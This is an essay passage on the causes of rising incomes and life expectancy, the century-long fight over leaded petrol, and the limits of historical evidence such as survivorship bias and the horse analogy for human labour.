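Incomes and life expectancy have risen for partly different reasons. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in both periods, but life expectancy at any given income was much higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He estimated that rising income explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in world life expectancy between the two periods. The rest came from other changes, such as vaccines, insecticides and better knowledge of how diseases spread.

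The effect of any one measure is difficult to estimate. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect, though filtering the water still reduced infant deaths by around a tenth.

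There is better evidence that giving women the vote helped. American states did so at different times, which let Miller compare states just before and after the change. In a 2008 study, he found that local spending on public health rose quickly once women could vote, and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Markets helped pay for that spending, but they hadn't brought it about before women could vote.

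The case for crediting markets with the fall in poverty is much stronger. China's life expectancy rose by decades under central planning, although the same government caused a famine that killed tens of millions around 1960. Its incomes began to rise quickly only after it started opening its economy to markets in 1978. Mahler likewise credits periods of rapid growth with much of the worldwide fall in poverty. But 33 of the 43 countries that are not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Conflict limits what businesses can do for the poor, for example when militias control the roads.

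No calculation can divide the credit exactly. A vaccine saves a child only if a scientist invents it, a factory makes it and a nurse gives it. If any one of the three is missing, the child dies, so the whole gain could be credited to each of them.

### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. This benefited drivers, but the price they paid for petrol did not include the harm to everybody who lived near a road and so breathed the lead.

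The danger of leaded gasoline was known by 1924, when five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Sales stopped while a government committee investigated, but in 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination while trying to measure the age of the Earth, argued that people were carrying far more lead than was natural.

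The correction took another thirty years in the United States. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other pollutants. They did so with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins, so new cars needed unleaded fuel from 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol, and won in court in 1976 when the industry sued. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

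Scientists, legislators and judges forced refiners to take lead out of gasoline. Markets made this cheaper, because in the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency let refiners trade the right to add lead, so those that could remove it most cheaply went first. Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, agreeing the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first scientific warning in 1974. Accelerationists can fairly say that societies notice and correct harms. But even the ozone response took more than a decade, and in both cases the harm built up slowly enough for the correction to work.

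### What one history leaves out

Divided countries such as Korea are the nearest thing to a controlled test of how markets affect growth. Koreans shared a history but came under different systems after 1945, and the South became many times richer than the North. This is strong evidence against central planning but weaker evidence for leaving markets alone, since South Korea's government directed credit to chosen industries and protected them from foreign competition while they grew.

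The record also comes from survivors. A captive who died at sea earned no wage, so average wage figures leave her out. The same problem affects judgements about the risk of catastrophe. In 1962 a Soviet submarine officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. If 100 worlds had each run a 30 per cent risk of destroying themselves in the twentieth century, about 70 would have survived. Historians in those worlds would all describe a century of rising incomes, and might well conclude that the risk had been small.

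Throughout this history, the economy needed human labour. The World Bank observes that the only productive asset of nearly all poor households is their capacity to work, and most of its advice on ending poverty is about how to raise their earnings from that work. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose labour was once just as necessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, while the country's output kept growing. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, but the last two centuries have not tested how well these rights protect a population whose work nobody needs.
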